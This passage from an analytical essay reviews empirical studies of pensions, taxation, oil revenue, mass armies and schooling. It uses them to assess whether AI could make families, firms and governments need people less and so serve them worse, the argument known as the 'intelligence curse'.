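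Bau found some support for this. The effects were concentrated in the third of provinces with the most offices for their size, where the shortfall in secondary schooling was about 11 points. There was no clear effect in the middle third. We would expect this pattern if a custom survives when a few people abandon it but ends when more do, although the provinces with the most offices may have been unusual in other ways. If Bau is right, a girl could lose schooling because other people's parents had pensions, even if her own did not. Bau, Lowes and Montero (2025), in *Culture, Policy, and Economic Development*, count the Indonesian and Ghanaian results among several examples of fairly rapid cultural change.

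Ghana's scheme, which began in 1972, was compulsory for workplaces with at least five workers. Most of the groups concerned kept sons at home, and their sons lost schooling. Bau had no data on where the scheme was strongest, so this test relies on custom and birth year alone and is weaker than the Indonesian one. Adding a comparison with daughters gave a similar result for primary school, a shortfall of 3.5 points. The two countries differ a great deal, and Bau points out that Indonesia is mostly Muslim and Ghana mostly Christian. Since daughters lost out in one country and sons in the other, a general prejudice against girls cannot explain both results.

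These findings are the best evidence for premise 2. Parents who no longer needed a particular child invested less in that child, though nothing suggests they had stopped loving her. Most of the children who would otherwise have finished school evidently still did.

It is also unclear whether the daughters were worse off overall. They had less schooling, but they were freer to live where they liked and no longer had to share their income. Daughters who lived apart from their parents were no more likely to send them money, but the pension probably roughly replaced the support the parents lost. On Bau's rough calculation, it was worth about as much to them as the consumption they would have gained by living with a daughter.

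Parents who need a child invest in whatever will make the child useful to them, which for some children isn't school. Bau cites research by Jensen and Miller in India, where educated children are much more likely to move away. Parents there may limit the schooling of a child they want to keep at home, and a pension could lead them to educate that child more.

### Sons in rural China

Rural China is a clearer case of some people benefiting from being needed at the expense of others. About 30 per cent of older people there live with a son and 5 per cent with a daughter. When a son marries, his parents usually pay a brideprice, which averaged about 22,900 yuan between 2000 and 2015. The dowry from a bride's parents averaged about 13,300 yuan. Guo, Huang and Wang (2025) argue in *Public pensions and family dynamics* that the brideprice is partly an investment in future care, much of which the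 son's wife will provide. Parents who paid a higher brideprice were more likely to have a son who lived with them and helped them, but a larger dowry was not associated with more help from a daughter.

The New Rural Pension Scheme reached different counties in different years between 2009 and 2012, so Guo and colleagues could compare changes among rural people with changes among urban people in the same counties, who could not join. As in Chen's study of the same scheme, some sons moved out, while daughters' living arrangements and the money that children sent hardly changed. Married sons became 5.2 percentage points (18 per cent) less likely to live with their parents. They also became 6 points (42 per cent) less likely to give physical help to parents who needed it, though the 95 per cent range for that estimate runs from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 1. Married daughters' help did not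 change significantly.

Parents also invested less in their sons. Among parents who paid a brideprice, the amount fell by about 43 per cent, with a range of roughly 11 to 63 per cent. Guo and colleagues report a fall of 55.4 per cent, but that figure is a difference in logarithms. Dowries did not fall significantly. As in Indonesia, once parents had a pension, they gave less to the child who was by custom responsible for them.

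But the same need had led some parents to avoid having daughters. In 2008, about 120 boys were born for every 100 girls in rural China, because some parents used prenatal tests to select boys. In data on about 194,000 births, Guo and colleagues found that the pension raised the chance that a newborn was a girl by 2.8 percentage points, which would lower the ratio from 120 boys per 100 girls to about 107. The estimate is imprecise (0.3 to 5.3 points), and the effect is surprisingly large for such a small pension. But earlier work on a previous rural pension also found a shift toward girls, and urban families showed no such change.

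In this case, a serious harm was reduced because parents needed sons less. Parents had relied on sons rather than daughters, which gave sons a claim on the family's money and made daughters a poor investment. An advocate of mutual dependence has to count such cases too, because being needed can make people secure, but some people may not be needed.

Shan and Park (2025), in *Access to Pensions, Old-Age Support, and Child Investment in China*, found that working-age adults, especially men, gave their elderly parents less after the rural pension arrived. Those with children spent more on educating their sons, but not their daughters, and may have used some of the money they no longer gave their parents. Sons therefore kept some advantages, and a fall in the brideprice does not mean that every kind of investment in them fell.

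### Fewer children

Parents who expect to rely on their children may also have more of them. Economists call this the old-age security motive, and it implies that pensions should reduce births. This is difficult to test because countries tend to introduce pensions as they become richer and more urban. A fall in births can also lead people to demand pensions, since they will have fewer children to rely on.

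Namibia is an unusually good test case. Under apartheid, its old-age pension paid the largest black ethnic groups 55 rand a month, some other groups up to 75 rand, and white people 382 rand. Local administration was so uneven that in some regions fewer than a third of eligible black people received anything. After independence, the government made the pension equal for everyone and hired a company to deliver it in cash from vehicles with fingerprint readers. The share of eligible people who received it rose from about half in 1993–94 to 88 per cent in 1998. By then the pension was worth three times the poverty line.

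Rossi and Godard (2022), in *The Old-Age Security Motive for Fertility*, used these differences to estimate how much pensions reduce births. They compared black Namibians according to how well their region and ethnic group had fared under the old system. Before the reform, those whose region and group had fared worse had more children, and the difference was greatest among women aged 30 to 45. The gap began to close when the government announced the reform, and disappeared within a decade, mainly because women stopped having children sooner rather than starting later. Rossi and Godard predict that a similar pension would reduce the average family by about one child in other sub-Saharan African countries.

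They also found that a first pension matters more than a later increase. Parents with no pension face ruin if their children fail to support them, so they have extra children. Even a basic pension removes the worst of that risk. Having many children also keeps parents from depending on any one of them, which gives each child less leverage.

Brazil's results are similar. In 1991 it extended generous pensions to rural workers, including women, whom the old system had largely excluded. Danzer and Zyska (2023) found in *Pensions and Fertility* that the pensions rural workers could expect more than tripled in value, and that the chance of a woman of childbearing age having a baby fell by 8 per cent in the short run. The fall came entirely from women aged 30 to 44, whose chance of giving birth in a given year dropped by 24 per cent. Within 20 years, women were having 1.3 fewer children by the age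 of 45. The response was strongest among mothers who already had a son, which fits with Brazilian families usually leaving their land to sons.

Brazil's pensioners still depended on younger people, because workers' contributions paid for the pension. Each couple needed its own children less, but pensioners as a group needed a younger generation to work and pay in, and fewer births meant fewer contributors later. If AI did that work instead, pensioners might not need younger workers either.

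Evidence from Germany, which introduced the first large social insurance system in the 1880s, supports the theory less well. Guinnane and Streb (2021), in *The Introduction of Bismarck's Social Security System and Its Effects on Marriage*, found that the old-age pension on its own tended to reduce marriages in Prussia, while health and accident insurance increased them. The effects cancelled out for people with all three, and births changed little overall.

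Guinnane and Streb's earlier version, *Bismarck to No Effect* (2019), disputes an estimate that the pension accounted for 15 per cent of the fall in German fertility in the late nineteenth century. That estimate compared 23 large districts averaging 2.2 million people, considered only the pension and did not treat marriage separately. Guinnane and Streb compared about 450 Prussian counties averaging 62,000 people. Their finer comparison seems more reliable for Prussia, but it does not cover the rest of Germany.

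*Bismarck in the Bedroom?* looks at 23 national pension reforms since 1870 and finds no robust average effect on births, though births fell after some of the reforms, as the theory predicts. Country-level comparisons may be too crude to detect a modest effect. The motive to have children for support in old age may also be strong only where parents have few other ways to provide for it, as in rural Namibia and Brazil. I expect a smaller effect in a rich country, where children are expensive to raise and few parents expect to be supported by them.

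A fall in births shows that need affects whether some relationships begin, at least in poorer countries. It fits premise 2 poorly, because a child who is never born is not neglected. People who have fewer children because of a pension may also have fewer relatives to turn to if the pension fails.

### Older women in South Africa

Unlike the children in Indonesia and Ghana, who could not bargain over their schooling, adults can bargain, and a pension may strengthen the position of the person who receives it. In the first wave of South Africa's National Income Dynamics Study, members of each household reported who had the main say over everyday purchases, large purchases, where the household lived and who could live in it. Women could draw the state pension from 60 and men from 65, so a sudden change at those ages in who had the main say would suggest that the pension had caused it.

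Among black women, the chance of being the main decision-maker for everyday purchases jumped by about 15 percentage points at age 60, compared with an overall average of 64 per cent. A woman counted as the main decision-maker only if everyone in the household agreed that she was. Women's chance of having the main say in all four areas jumped by about as much. Men showed no increase at age 65. The estimates for men were slightly negative but imprecise, and they differed significantly from those for women.

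A likely reason for the difference is that the pension changed women's finances more. A woman who has spent most of her life caring for relatives may have little income of her own before 60, whereas a man who has been earning may exchange a wage for a pension and bring no more money into the household than before.

Some of the power the women gained may have come from older men. In households where a woman in her fifties lived with an older man, he was the main decision-maker for everyday purchases in 47 per cent and she was in 28 per cent. Once she reached pension age, the probability that he was in charge fell by an estimated 10 to 14 percentage points, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. Where there was no older man, the woman was usually in charge already, and the pension mostly reduced disagreement about whether she was. In those households she seems to have gained a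 more secure position rather than taken power from someone else.

The result is weaker in the study's later waves. The estimated jump for women was only 3 to 5 points in the second wave and 5 to 9 in the third, and most of these estimates were not statistically significant. By then, interviewers had started questioning the oldest woman in each household instead of its head. This led to more older women of every age being recorded as decision-makers, which would make a jump at 60 harder to detect. The change in method may explain the weaker results, but the 15-point figure is still supported by only one survey.

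Grandchildren may have gained too. Esther Duflo studied the same pension in the early 1990s and found that when a woman in the household received it, young girls were better nourished, judging by their height and weight. Boys benefited little, and the pension had no similar effect when a man received it. Part of the effect could come from changes in which children lived with a pensioner. Bau cites work by Hamoudi and Thomas showing that the pension changed the make-up of households, although Jensen found no significant change in who lived with whom. If the result holds, a payment that made grandmothers less dependent on their relatives led to more support for their granddaughters.

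### Independence from relatives

Feminists have long argued that a woman with her own income is harder for her relatives to control. The philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in 1989 that a wife who has given up paid work usually has more to lose from divorce than her husband, and so has less say in the marriage. A payment in her own name means she would lose less by divorcing, which strengthens her position in the marriage even if she never leaves.

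This argument suggests that depending on family is not necessarily safer than depending on a distant provider. A husband or son can also cut off support, and he may do it in a private quarrel that no court or newspaper hears about. A pension office pays by a published rule, so it cannot easily single out one woman for disobeying. Someone with a violent or domineering relative probably gains much more freedom by depending on the state instead.

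Pensions can also free people who never receive them. In rural China, when a married son lives with his parents, his wife often does much of the caring. If the couple moves out because his parents have a pension, she probably has less of this work to do. The parents may miss her help, but their need for it had not necessarily given her much power, because her husband's family had helped to pay for the arrangement under which she provided it, and she may have had nowhere else to go.

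A daughter-in-law who cannot leave has little leverage, however much others need her. East Germans were in the same position before 1989. More money for her parents-in-law might end her obligation to them, but she would need her own income to afford a separate home.

### What decides who gains

The same payment can weaken one person's leverage and strengthen another's. As with Emerson's three children, the effect depends mostly on who gets the new alternative. In Indonesia, Astek gave parents an alternative to their daughters' support, while the daughters still depended on their parents' money for school. In South Africa, the pension gave older women an alternative to their relatives' support. It also made the relatives depend more on the women, because they wanted a share of the income.

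The gain also depends on what a person had before. A pension that doubles a woman's income changes her position far more than one that replaces a man's wage. Whether relatives who are no longer needed lose out depends largely on whether they have support for some other reason. A daughter whose parents would have paid for her schooling out of love loses nothing when they get a pension, and neither does one who lives where school is free and compulsory. The people at risk are those who receive something valuable mainly because they will be useful later, and who have no legal right to it.

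Premise 2 is therefore partly right. Some people got less once their relatives needed them less, but the losses in schooling were modest, and in China a weaker need for sons also helped daughters. None of the studies supports the stronger claim that people who are not needed get nothing. The studies also concern families, in which affection can lead people to support relatives they no longer need.

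Unlike these pensions, a universal income, whether or not AI paid for it, would give both parents and daughters an alternative to relying on each other. Astek gave savings to workers, but their daughters still relied on whatever their parents chose to spend on them. With a universal income, a daughter who received less from her parents would at least have her own money once she was an adult. That might make families more equal, but it might also give their members less reason to invest in one another.

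## Do governments serve people better when they need them?

Premise 3 extends the argument from families to firms and states. A government lacks a relative's affection, but citizens in a democracy can vote it out. An elected government therefore wants the vote of every adult citizen, including pensioners and others who do no paid work.

A pension funded by younger workers, as in Brazil, also differs from income supplied by AI because it keeps the government dependent on workers. A mother who once relied on one son relies instead on, say, 40 million workers, and no single worker has any hold over her. But the government needs them as a group, so it has a reason to keep them healthy, trained and willing to pay. If machines did most of the work, a government could fund the same pension by taxing the companies that owned the machines, and it would lose that reason.

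Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state in that position would have little incentive to ensure its citizens were represented, and that voting would then influence it less. No country has yet reached that point, but past governments provide partial tests, because they needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and pupils more at some times than at others.

### Taxes as a bargaining chip

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers gave their subjects a say in government partly because wars had become more expensive. Income from royal land and the sale of offices no longer covered the cost, so rulers had to tax a much larger part of the population. People resisted, and rulers made concessions to get the money. The political scientist Margaret Levi looked at this bargain from the ruler's side and argued that collecting taxes costs much less when most people pay voluntarily than when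 everyone has to be forced. People are more willing to pay if they think the ruler will keep his promises and their neighbours are paying too.

On this account, taxpayers have leverage only if they can withhold the money. *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (Paler 2012) describes a model by Bates and Lien in which a government gives way most readily to people who can move their wealth. A ruler may need both a merchant and a farmer but listen only to the merchant, because he can send his gold to another port and the farmer cannot move his field. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) quotes John Waterbury's view that heavy taxes in the Middle East led to rural revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

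Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, tested the bargaining account in a place where the state had hardly taxed anyone. In 2016 the provincial government in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, began its first campaign to collect property tax from ordinary residents, and chose at random which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods to include. In the chosen neighbourhoods, collectors went from door to door, registered owners, wrote a tax number on each house and asked for the money on the spot. In the rest, owners were supposed to pay at the tax ministry. In the neighbourhoods with collectors, 11.6 per cent of owners paid, compared with 0.1 per cent elsewhere.

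The government also held public meetings about taxes and spending, and put a box in the city centre for anonymous assessments of its performance. People in the taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a meeting or submit an assessment, a rise of 31 per cent. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in travel and lost time. Weigel measured participation an average of eight months after the tax collection and saw no sign that the effect was fading.

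Weigel sees this mainly as bargaining. Most comments at the meetings were demands for better public services or more say in politics in return for future taxes. One resident complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" Households the collectors had registered were about 4 percentage points more likely to take part than those they had missed, and whether a household had paid made no difference.

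Weigel also points out that 86 per cent of the participants in taxed neighbourhoods had not paid, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 88 per cent of all owners there had not paid. Some people may instead have concluded from the collectors' visits that the government was now capable enough to be worth petitioning. The effect was larger in neighbourhoods that had seen little of the state before, which supports this explanation. However, people who lived next to a taxed neighbourhood and could see the collectors at work were no more likely to take part than others, which counts against it.

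ICTD, a research centre that studies taxation in poorer countries, notes that people may become less engaged as they get used to paying. A bigger limitation for premise 3 is that the experiment measured what citizens did, not whether the government listened to them. Citizens had little leverage, since the property tax made up just under 5 per cent of the province's revenue.

Some evidence about the government's response comes from Sierra Leone, where some districts began reforming property tax in 2013. Prichard, Jibao and Orgeira Pillai (2024), in *Sub-national property tax reform and tax bargaining*, surveyed people in those districts and in comparison districts in 2012 and 2017. People in the reformed districts reported large improvements in public services. They also knew more about politics and were more inclined to make their taxes conditional on what they got for them. Tilly and Levi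 would predict this, but local governments with more money can improve services even if nobody presses them to.

### Money that citizens never held

For AI, the more useful comparison is between a government funded by taxes and one funded by other income. Paler tested this comparison on a small scale in Blora, an oil- and gas-producing district of Indonesia, in the three months before a 2010 election for district head. The experiment included 1,863 randomly chosen adults from 93 villages. One group paid a simulated tax to the district and heard how much of the district's budget came from taxes. The other group paid nothing and heard how much came from windfalls, such as oil revenue and transfers from the central government.

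People in the tax group were 5 percentage points more willing to monitor the budget and 6 points more likely to use a postcard to tell the district head that they were dissatisfied. They were no more likely to send a postcard overall, or to take part in politics in other ways. Paler, who published the results in *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), argues that the tax made people feel that the budget belonged to them. According to FORRT, which keeps a public record of replications, researchers who reran the analysis reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked.

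Paler also told some people in each group how the district had spent its money. As a result, the share who thought the government was doing worse than they had believed rose by 44 points, and the rise was about the same in both groups. The windfall group acted on the bad news at least as strongly as the tax group did. So citizens whose government is funded by windfalls may watch it less closely, but they do not seem more forgiving of waste when they learn about it.

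Research in Ghana and Uganda casts doubt on whether taxes affect what citizens demand. De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues ran identical experiments in the two countries and found that people demanded as much accountability for oil and aid revenue as for taxes (*Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes*). One reason may be that people hardly notice value-added tax, because shops include it in their prices. Another is that many people there feel that all public money is theirs, wherever it comes from. In a related set of experiments, *Owning It* found that people with a stronger sense of ownership demanded more from their government.

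In the *Accountability and taxation* experiment, taxation increased people's demands when they had earned the money through their own work and held it before it was taxed. People would not have earned or held the revenue from AI companies. The results from Ghana and Uganda suggest that they could still come to regard it as theirs, and a government might encourage or discourage this.

But citizens can make demands without having leverage. The residents of Kananga could refuse to pay until the government did something about erosion. Citizens who feel they own the oil revenue may be just as angry, but they have no payment to withhold, so they can only make the government listen through elections or by causing trouble.

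### Oil and autocracy

A rentier state gets most of its income from sources such as oil and depends little on taxing its citizens. In Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Libya and several of their neighbours, oil sales have at times provided more than half of government revenue. If governments respond to citizens because they need those citizens, rentier states should be less responsive than other states.

In the 2001 article, Ross used data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 to argue that oil makes governments less democratic, and considered several reasons. A government with oil revenue can keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to demand a say. It can also spend more on patronage, or on police and soldiers. Oil-based growth may also fail to bring the social changes that usually encourage democracy. Only the tax explanation depends on the government needing its people less, since a dictator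 with oil money could hire more police even if he also taxed everyone heavily.

Saudi Arabia might have been an absolute monarchy even without oil, and we can't find out by comparing it with Denmark, because the two countries differ in many other ways. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with itself over time, using records that go back to 1800. Countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and in many versions of the analysis they became more democratic.

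Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that oil's effect on democracy had changed. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies kept most of the profit from oil outside the West. During the 1970s, governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts, and took most of the profit themselves. From 1940 to 1980, countries that produced at least $100 of oil per person a year became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. With a threshold of $500 per person, they did so at five times the rate.

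Andersen and Ross also object to how Haber and Menaldo interpreted individual countries. Haber and Menaldo looked at 53 countries that relied on natural resources and concluded that resources had done no harm in 45 of them, since most had become more democratic over time. But countries without oil had become more democratic much faster.

The timing is fairly good evidence that a government's need for its people matters. Many of these countries had produced oil for decades before 1980, but their governments couldn't fund themselves from it until then. The timing doesn't show that low taxes were the reason, because the oil money also paid for patronage and police.

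*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviews the dispute, though Ross is a party to it. One analysis that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. A short rise in oil income seems to make little difference, while years of high income help autocrats survive, possibly because it takes time to build a system for distributing the money. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) still finds no robust long-run effect. On balance, oil revenue has probably helped autocrats stay in power since the 1970s. Countries whose oil production later declined have mostly become more democratic, which supports this conclusion.

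A government's need for taxes can hinder democracy. Ross describes Thad Dunning's argument that wealthy people in very unequal countries resist democracy because they fear that poor voters will take their property. Oil revenue gives a government something else to redistribute, so the wealthy have less to fear. Dunning uses this to explain why oil seems to have helped democracy in Latin America.

Rentier states also differ widely in how they treat their citizens. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay arguing that AI could give governments the incentives of oil states, quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had a little over $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and both had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea,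 infant mortality fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think credible threats of revolt led Oman's rulers to provide for the population. If so, Omanis got clinics because they could cause trouble, and in Mohseni's model people keep that leverage even when nobody needs their work.

The Gulf monarchies do need workers, but most of them are foreigners, who make up close to nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. These migrants keep the economy running but have no vote, and an employer who loses one can usually recruit another. Citizens, whose work the state needs much less, get generous public services and often a government job. This fits Emerson's account, because the state depends heavily on migrants as a group but hardly at all on any one of them, and they have little chance to organise.

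### Soldiers

Governments have also needed people to fight. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that railways let governments move and supply much larger armies in the nineteenth century, and that precise long-range weapons later made such armies less useful. Between these two changes, governments depended on ordinary men more than before or since.

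Taxes on the rich rose steeply in that period. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) collected inheritance tax rates from 1816 to 2000 and tested whether the rates rose after a country gave more people the vote or after it mobilised for a mass war. They found very strong evidence that mass war raised the rates and little evidence that wider suffrage did. Income taxes on the rich also rose. In the United States, the top rate went from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918.

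Their explanation, developed in *Taxing the Rich* (2016), is about fairness. The state had forced young men to risk their lives, while many wealthy people stayed home and some profited from the war. High taxes on wealth therefore seemed a reasonable way to even out the sacrifice. This differs from the bargain in Kananga because a conscript could rarely refuse to serve. His claim rested on what he had already given, and it could persuade voters and politicians only if they cared about fairness.

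Britain's wars against Napoleon were extremely expensive, yet the income tax that helped to pay for them never went above 10 per cent, so a desperate need for money may not fully explain why governments tax the rich during big wars. Haffert (2019), in *War Mobilization or War Destruction?*, argues that researchers should separate the effect of mobilising men from the effect of wartime destruction. The two world wars also hit many countries at once and coincided with the Russian Revolution and the rise of labour parties, which makes it hard to generalise from them. Politicians may have taxed the rich because they feared an uprising.

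The link between mass armies and the right to vote is weaker. Swedish campaigners demanded "one man, one gun, one vote", and most men there could vote by 1911, ten years after the country introduced general conscription. In 1918, Britain extended the vote to nearly all adult men, up from about six in ten. But Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 and had no elected national parliament until 1906, after a revolution. Women in New Zealand gained the vote in 1893 without serving in the army, while Switzerland, which relied on a citizen army, did not let women vote in national elections until 1971.

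In *Conquered or Granted?*, a study of extensions of the vote around the world, Przeworski (2009) offers another explanation: governments usually gave the vote to poorer men in response to unrest, and to women when parties expected to gain from their votes. Mass armies may have made unrest more frightening by teaching millions of men to use rifles. This makes it hard to tell whether rulers gave way because they needed these men or because they feared them. The difference could matter a great deal in a highly automated economy, where a government might still fear people long after it had stopped needing them.

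### Schools

A government might educate people whose work, taxes or military service it wants, much as parents in Indonesia educated the daughters they expected to need. In *Education and Military Rivalry* (2019), Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues found that countries invested more in education when they faced military threats. This supports premise 3 in one respect, because governments spent more on people when they had more use for them.

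*The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (Paglayan, 2021) found, using data on 109 countries over 200 years, that becoming a democracy had little or no effect on primary enrolment on average. Many people assume that democracy led to mass schooling because poor voters would demand it, but state-controlled primary schooling began almost a century before democracy in the typical country. In three-quarters of countries, most children could already go to primary school before democracy arrived. Democracy could raise enrolment where most children had no school, but few countries were in that position by the time they became democratic.

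Paglayan (2022), in *Education or Indoctrination?*, explains that autocrats built the schools to teach children to obey, because civil wars and large revolts had made them worry that ordinary people were unruly. Using data from Europe and Latin America, she found that primary schooling tended to expand after internal conflict. In Chile, for example, the government expanded schooling most in rebel provinces after the civil war of 1859.

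Children still learned to read in these schools, and some presumably read things the government disliked. But the state had not built the schools in exchange for anything, and parents gained no say in the curriculum. A government that needs people's obedience may invest in them to get it without giving them any influence over its decisions.

This weakens premise 3 in one way and supports it in another. If rulers built schools mainly to keep order, they might keep them open even when AI could do the pupils' future jobs. But that reason would disappear if the state found a cheaper way to keep order. Schooling would then depend on whether anyone besides the ruler could insist on the spending.

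### Democracies that need people less

Voters in an established democracy can insist that their government serve them. Most of the evidence so far concerns countries where people could not do this or were still trying to win the vote. For Premise 3 to hold, governments must also become less responsive when they stop needing people who already have rights.

Norway is the best-known reason to doubt that governments serve people better when they need them. *The Intelligence Curse* puts Norway's oil income at about 30 per cent of state revenue. The country has saved more than $1.7 trillion in a public fund, or over $300,000 per person, and remains one of the most democratic states in the world. The economist Steinar Holden points out that when Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and an active press. Norwegians, who already had strong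 institutions, were evidently able to keep control of a very large windfall.

But Norway's government never stopped needing Norwegians. If oil supplied 30 per cent of its revenue, it had to raise the rest elsewhere, much of it by taxing people's work and spending. It also needed people to staff its hospitals, schools and army. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can add a large windfall to its taxes without harm, but a democracy funded almost entirely by a windfall would be a much harder test.

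Timor-Leste comes closer to that. It is one of the world's most oil-dependent countries, and it has become a stable democracy even though it is poor and had weak institutions when the oil money arrived. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* concludes that Guyana's huge oil discovery has not fundamentally changed its politics, and that researchers may blame oil for tensions that were there before. Both countries are small, and Guyana has had oil revenue for only a few years.

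Comparisons across many countries don't settle the matter. In the 2015 review, Ross reports that some studies find oil makes democracies more stable, while others find no effect. A few suggest that oil protects rich democracies with strong institutions and harms poorer ones.

Comparisons within countries are more worrying. Ross lists seven studies of places with regular elections, including parts of Argentina, Brazil, India and the United States. In all seven, windfalls helped local politicians stay in office longer. In Brazil, a 10 per cent rise in transfers from the central government went with a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption that auditors found, and with less educated mayoral candidates. People in these places could still vote, but their votes seem to have disciplined politicians less. Voters may have kept politicians in office because they liked what the money bought,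 but that would not explain the corruption.

*Can Oil Windfalls Decrease Fiscal Accountability?* (2025) reports a similar loss of discipline in a rich democracy, among American states without term limits between 1963 and 2007. After an oil windfall, these states behaved like states whose leaders could not run again. They raised both taxes and spending, and their economies grew more slowly. This happened only when a Democrat was in office, which is hard to explain if the cause is simply that the state needed its taxpayers less. The rise in taxes is also the opposite of what rentier theory predicts.

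Washington State University's *Higher tax burden, less corruption* (2026) describes an American study of whether heavier local taxes reduce corruption. In 2017, Congress limited the state and local taxes that people could deduct on their federal return to $10,000, so local taxes cost many people more. The researchers estimate that a 1 per cent rise in this burden was associated with 4.3 per cent fewer corruption convictions the following year. The effect was stronger where local journalists and the opposition party watched officials closely.

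Convictions are an imperfect measure of corruption because they also depend on how hard prosecutors look for it. The change in the law made taxpayers care more about what they were getting, as Paler's simulated tax did in Blora, but it did not make local governments need their taxpayers more. Congress has since raised the limit to $40,000 for 2025 to 2029, which will give researchers a rare chance to test directly whether corruption rises again as people feel the taxes less.

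The end of mass armies is another partial test. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, and neither took the vote away from anyone. But the top rate of American income tax fell from 70 per cent in 1980 to 28 per cent in 1988. Scheve and Stasavage think this was partly because politicians could no longer argue that the rich owed something to men who had fought. Inflation, foreign competition and new ideas about economics also pushed rates down, so the end of conscription may have played only a small part.

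These cases suggest that people do not quickly lose their rights when a government needs them less. They may get less out of using those rights, but this is much less certain. A government that did without soldiers still needed taxpayers, and a state with an oil windfall still needed nurses and teachers. No democracy has yet stopped needing most of its people for all these purposes at once.

Elections also rely on people's cooperation. A president who loses an election usually leaves office because the army, the police and the civil service would refuse to obey someone who stayed on illegally. Norway's voters could control their oil money partly because every Norwegian government has needed other Norwegians to carry out its orders.

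## How could AI make institutions need people less?

Premise 4 is that AI can do most of what institutions now need people for. That would include the work people pay tax on and much of the work of governing them. Oil can replace a government's tax revenue, but even the richest oil states still need people to police streets, teach classes and process passport applications.

### Votes, purchases and the need for workers

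Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies and states serve people as well as they do. One is explicit steering, in which people vote, choose what to buy, boycott firms and go on strike. The other is implicit alignment, in which institutions serve people because they need people's work and cooperation. In their example, farmers, drivers and baristas supply a cup of coffee mainly because they want to be paid, and the customer can pay because somebody needs her work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of output goes to pay for labour.

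They suspect that implicit alignment may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. Even the cruellest governments have needed people to grow food and carry out orders, which left those people some influence. Governments that could not meet basic needs eventually collapsed.

AI could weaken people's influence over institutions both as consumers and as workers. A household that loses its wages has less to spend, so firms have less reason to make what it wants. Workers also lose leverage from striking once machines can do their work. Voting power is less vulnerable because the right to vote doesn't depend on being economically useful.

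### What governments get from people

As AI systems took over people's work, more of a government's tax revenue would come from the firms that own or use those systems, so it would have less reason to invest in its workers.

Governments also need soldiers, police and spies. This limits how much harm a government can do to the groups these people come from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse orders. With autonomous weapons and automated surveillance, governments would need fewer people who could refuse. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government with such systems might predict and stop unrest before it had any effect. People could then lose even the leverage that comes from their rulers' fear of them.

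AI could also reduce the need for human officials. An official who applies a rule can use judgement, delay a cruel instruction or tell a journalist about it. AI systems would be cheaper and more consistent, and would not take bribes or build a following. Both an honest reformer and a dictator could want them for these reasons.

People write, interpret and enforce the law. Lawyers already use AI to draft contracts and analyse documents, and legislators and judges could come to rely on it too. The law might then become so complicated that nobody could use it without AI's help, which would make it harder for citizens to take the state to court.

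Unlike the other changes, the shift in tax revenue requires no government decision, because it happens as employers automate. A parliament could, however, reserve the jobs of judge, police officer and soldier for humans. The state would then still need some people's cooperation after it had stopped needing most people's taxes, but the leverage would belong mainly to whoever held those jobs.

### Why nobody has to intend it

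Suppose two insurance companies each spend £100 on handling a claim, and AI could do it for £60. If one company switches and cuts its prices, the other has to follow or lose its customers, even if its owner would rather keep the staff. If every industry does the same, most people lose wages, and no company can prevent that by keeping its own employees.

Kulveit and colleagues list further pressures. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a person needs years of training. Employers must pay social security contributions for people and follow rules on wages and safety, but few similar requirements apply to AI. Governments also compete with each other, and one that insists on human soldiers and officials may fall behind a rival that does not. It may fear that rival more than it fears becoming independent of its own citizens.

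Even before AI does the work, firms and students have less reason to invest in a skill they think it may soon have, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary. Indonesian parents responded similarly to their pensions by spending less on the schooling of daughters whose support they no longer expected to need.

Competition can force firms to adopt AI only when it saves them money, and so far it often has not. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) finds that about half of the firms using AI in Denmark report that it has not yet been profitable. A monopoly or a public agency also faces less pressure than the two insurers. The argument therefore explains why replacing people with AI would be hard to stop once AI was clearly cheaper, but not when that would happen.

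### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the political result of institutions needing people less the "intelligence curse". The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of some resource-rich countries to treat their people badly. They argue that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people both because people produce revenue and because they can threaten the organisations' hold on power. Once AI supplies the revenue, in their view, spending on schools, wages and public services no longer earns a return.

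They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, partly because it could do much of a government's work as well as pay for it. Oil eventually runs out, which gives a government some reason to develop its people's skills, as Saudi Arabia has begun to do. AI keeps improving, so a government relying on it would lack that reason. The curse would also affect companies, because a company that no longer competes for skilled staff has no reason to offer high salaries and free meals.

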